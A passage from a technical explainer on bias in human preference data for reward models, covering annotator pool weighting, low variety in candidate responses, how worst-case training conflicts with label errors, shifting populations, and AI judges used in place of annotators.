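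Most of the benefit came from scoring responses cautiously. When the same version used average scores, it scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. The method can detect disagreement only among annotators in the pool. If nearly all of them are well off, responses about the Pell Grant will look uncontroversial.

### Responses missing from the comparisons

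Annotators can choose only among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the dataset contains no comparison that could reveal this difference.

Γ and the weights may both be correct in such a case. Suppose the pool and the population are each evenly divided between two secular answers. The reward model correctly learns a reward gap of zero and passes every test on that pair, but it learns nothing about the answer many people wanted. Giving religious annotators more weight only amplifies their choice between two answers they did not want.

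The project measured how common this is by surveying about 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose among responses written to reflect different values along two scales, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival" values) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward both secular values and self-expression, compared with only 41% of people's preferences.

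Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling a model several times independently. On average, 15% of sets of four responses produced this way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the proportions rose to 60% and 53%.

The researchers tested whether this affected what a model could learn. They built three sets of candidate responses to PRISM prompts: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and varied responses from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then labeled which response better reflected a chosen value. After training on these labels, they measured the win rate, the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's response closer to that value than the original model's.

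| Candidate responses | Win rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Independent samples from one model | Close to 50% (chance) |
| Independent samples from 21 models | Close to 50% |
| Varied responses from one model | About 70–90% |

GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses but does not show that people would notice the same improvement. GPT-4o agreed with hand labels on 86% of comparisons for the traditional–secular scale and 78% for the other. Even with this imperfect agreement, the difference between chance and 70–90% is strong evidence that the choice of responses can limit learning more than the choice of labels.

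The project used varied responses for the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. This is the best available remedy, but it is incomplete. Even with a request for variety, 40% of sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. Variety also changes which alternatives each response is compared with, which can change the fitted ranking, as C did in the earlier example. Annotators explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons, and a developer could search those explanations for requests that none of the four responses met.

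### Dissent or error

The RU loss gives more weight to labels with large losses. If people with unusual tastes are under-represented, such a label may stand for many people outside the annotator pool, but it may also be a mistake. Sahoo and colleagues point out that methods for handling corrupted data do almost the opposite, reducing the influence of examples with large losses. An algorithm cannot be robust in general, since protecting against unrepresentative annotators can increase exposure to mislabeled data, and vice versa.

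In the two-group example, 70 of 100 labels favor A. If 10% of the labels were accidental reversals, the real share in the pool would be 0.75, so correcting for errors would raise the prediction. Correcting for selection with Γ = 1.5 instead lowers the prediction to 0.55. Both corrections start from the same 100 labels, so the right one cannot be determined from those labels.

Zhai and colleagues showed that label errors can do serious damage to CVaR training. They trained small neural networks to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. CVaR training was unstable until they removed the 1,000 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, after which it worked well. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but CVaR training became unstable again and much less accurate.

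DORO discards a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses in each batch, then applies worst-case training to the rest. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group.

| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Blond hair in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

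DORO did best on all three tasks, although the margins on the first were small. The researchers chose its settings using group labels, which a developer would not have if the relevant annotator characteristic was not recorded.

Discarding surprising labels is riskier for preferences, because there may be no objectively correct answer. In the two-group example, the ten most surprising labels would all be for B, and dropping them would raise A's share from 0.70 to 0.78. That helps if they were mistakes, but if they were genuine and A's share in the population is 0.60, it nearly doubles the error. Across a whole batch, the method would first discard labels from the few annotators who disagree with a large majority, because a label for B has a loss of 3.0 when the model gives A a 95% chance, but only 1.2 when it gives A a 70% chance.

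In theory, worst-case training may also be more sensitive to corrupted data. Mulumudi and colleagues proved an error bound in which the part due to corrupted data is inversely proportional to the fraction of losses that CVaR covers, so it is five times as large for the worst 20% as for the whole dataset. They propose splitting the data into blocks, capping extreme losses and taking the median result, but the full procedure is practical only for models with few parameters.

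*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives a bound with separate terms for reversed labels and limited data. Moving from all outcomes to the worst 25% doubles the limited-data term and quadruples the reversed-label term. The paper's CVaR covers a policy's worst outcomes, not the people least satisfied with it, so the result is only an analogy for annotator bias. The paper's remedy is more directly useful. It gives less weight to a comparison when the model is uncertain about that kind of comparison. It sets the weight without using the label, so unlike trimming, it cannot reduce a label's influence because the annotator disagreed with the model.

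These results don't rule out handling both problems together. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) studies how to do worst-case training efficiently, and with guaranteed error limits, on data that contain outliers. The conflict is also milder for the values of Γ that make sense for preferences. CVaR on the worst 10% of losses gives a mistaken label up to ten times its normal weight, whereas the RU loss with Γ = 1.5 gives it at most 1.5 times. Developers can also ask annotators to repeat some of their most surprising choices, since a real difference in taste should recur and a wrong click usually won't.

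### Changing populations and AI judges

A bound that was large enough when the annotators did their work may later be too small. In the earlier example with three target populations, Group 1 accounted for 80% of conversations, and the population share was 0.72. Suppose the product later spreads until the two groups have equal numbers of conversations. The population share falls to 0.60 while the pool share stays at 0.70, so the Γ needed rises from 1.07 to 1.33 and the direction of the bias reverses.

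A developer who knows which group users belong to can update the weights without collecting new labels. Changes in unrecorded characteristics are harder to track. The errors in the American vaccine surveys grew within months, and only official counts revealed this. Preferences may also change in response to the product. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people form some judgments from the options in front of them, so what users want may depend partly on the system being trained to learn it. If so, a fixed population share is the wrong model, and the developer has to keep measuring.

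Developers also increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. An AI judge has no age or country to weight by, and if it learned from an older pool's labels, it may reproduce that pool's bias. Its labels can also hide the disagreement that the bound relies on. Suppose a judge learned from the two-group pool that 70% of people prefer A, and now always picks the response with the higher score. Every new label on the pair favors A, so no value of Γ can recover the preference for B.

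Recording the judge's estimated probability instead of its choice would preserve the 70%, and the RU loss could then work as before. A small sample of people's current preferences could show how far the judge's estimates are from them and supply an offset to correct the estimates.

This matters less for tasks with checkable answers, which may partly replace human preferences in training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that possibility, but note that safety training, personalization and evaluation still rely on people's judgments of what is acceptable or helpful. Annotators are also most likely to disagree with the public, or with their own earlier answers, on these judgments.
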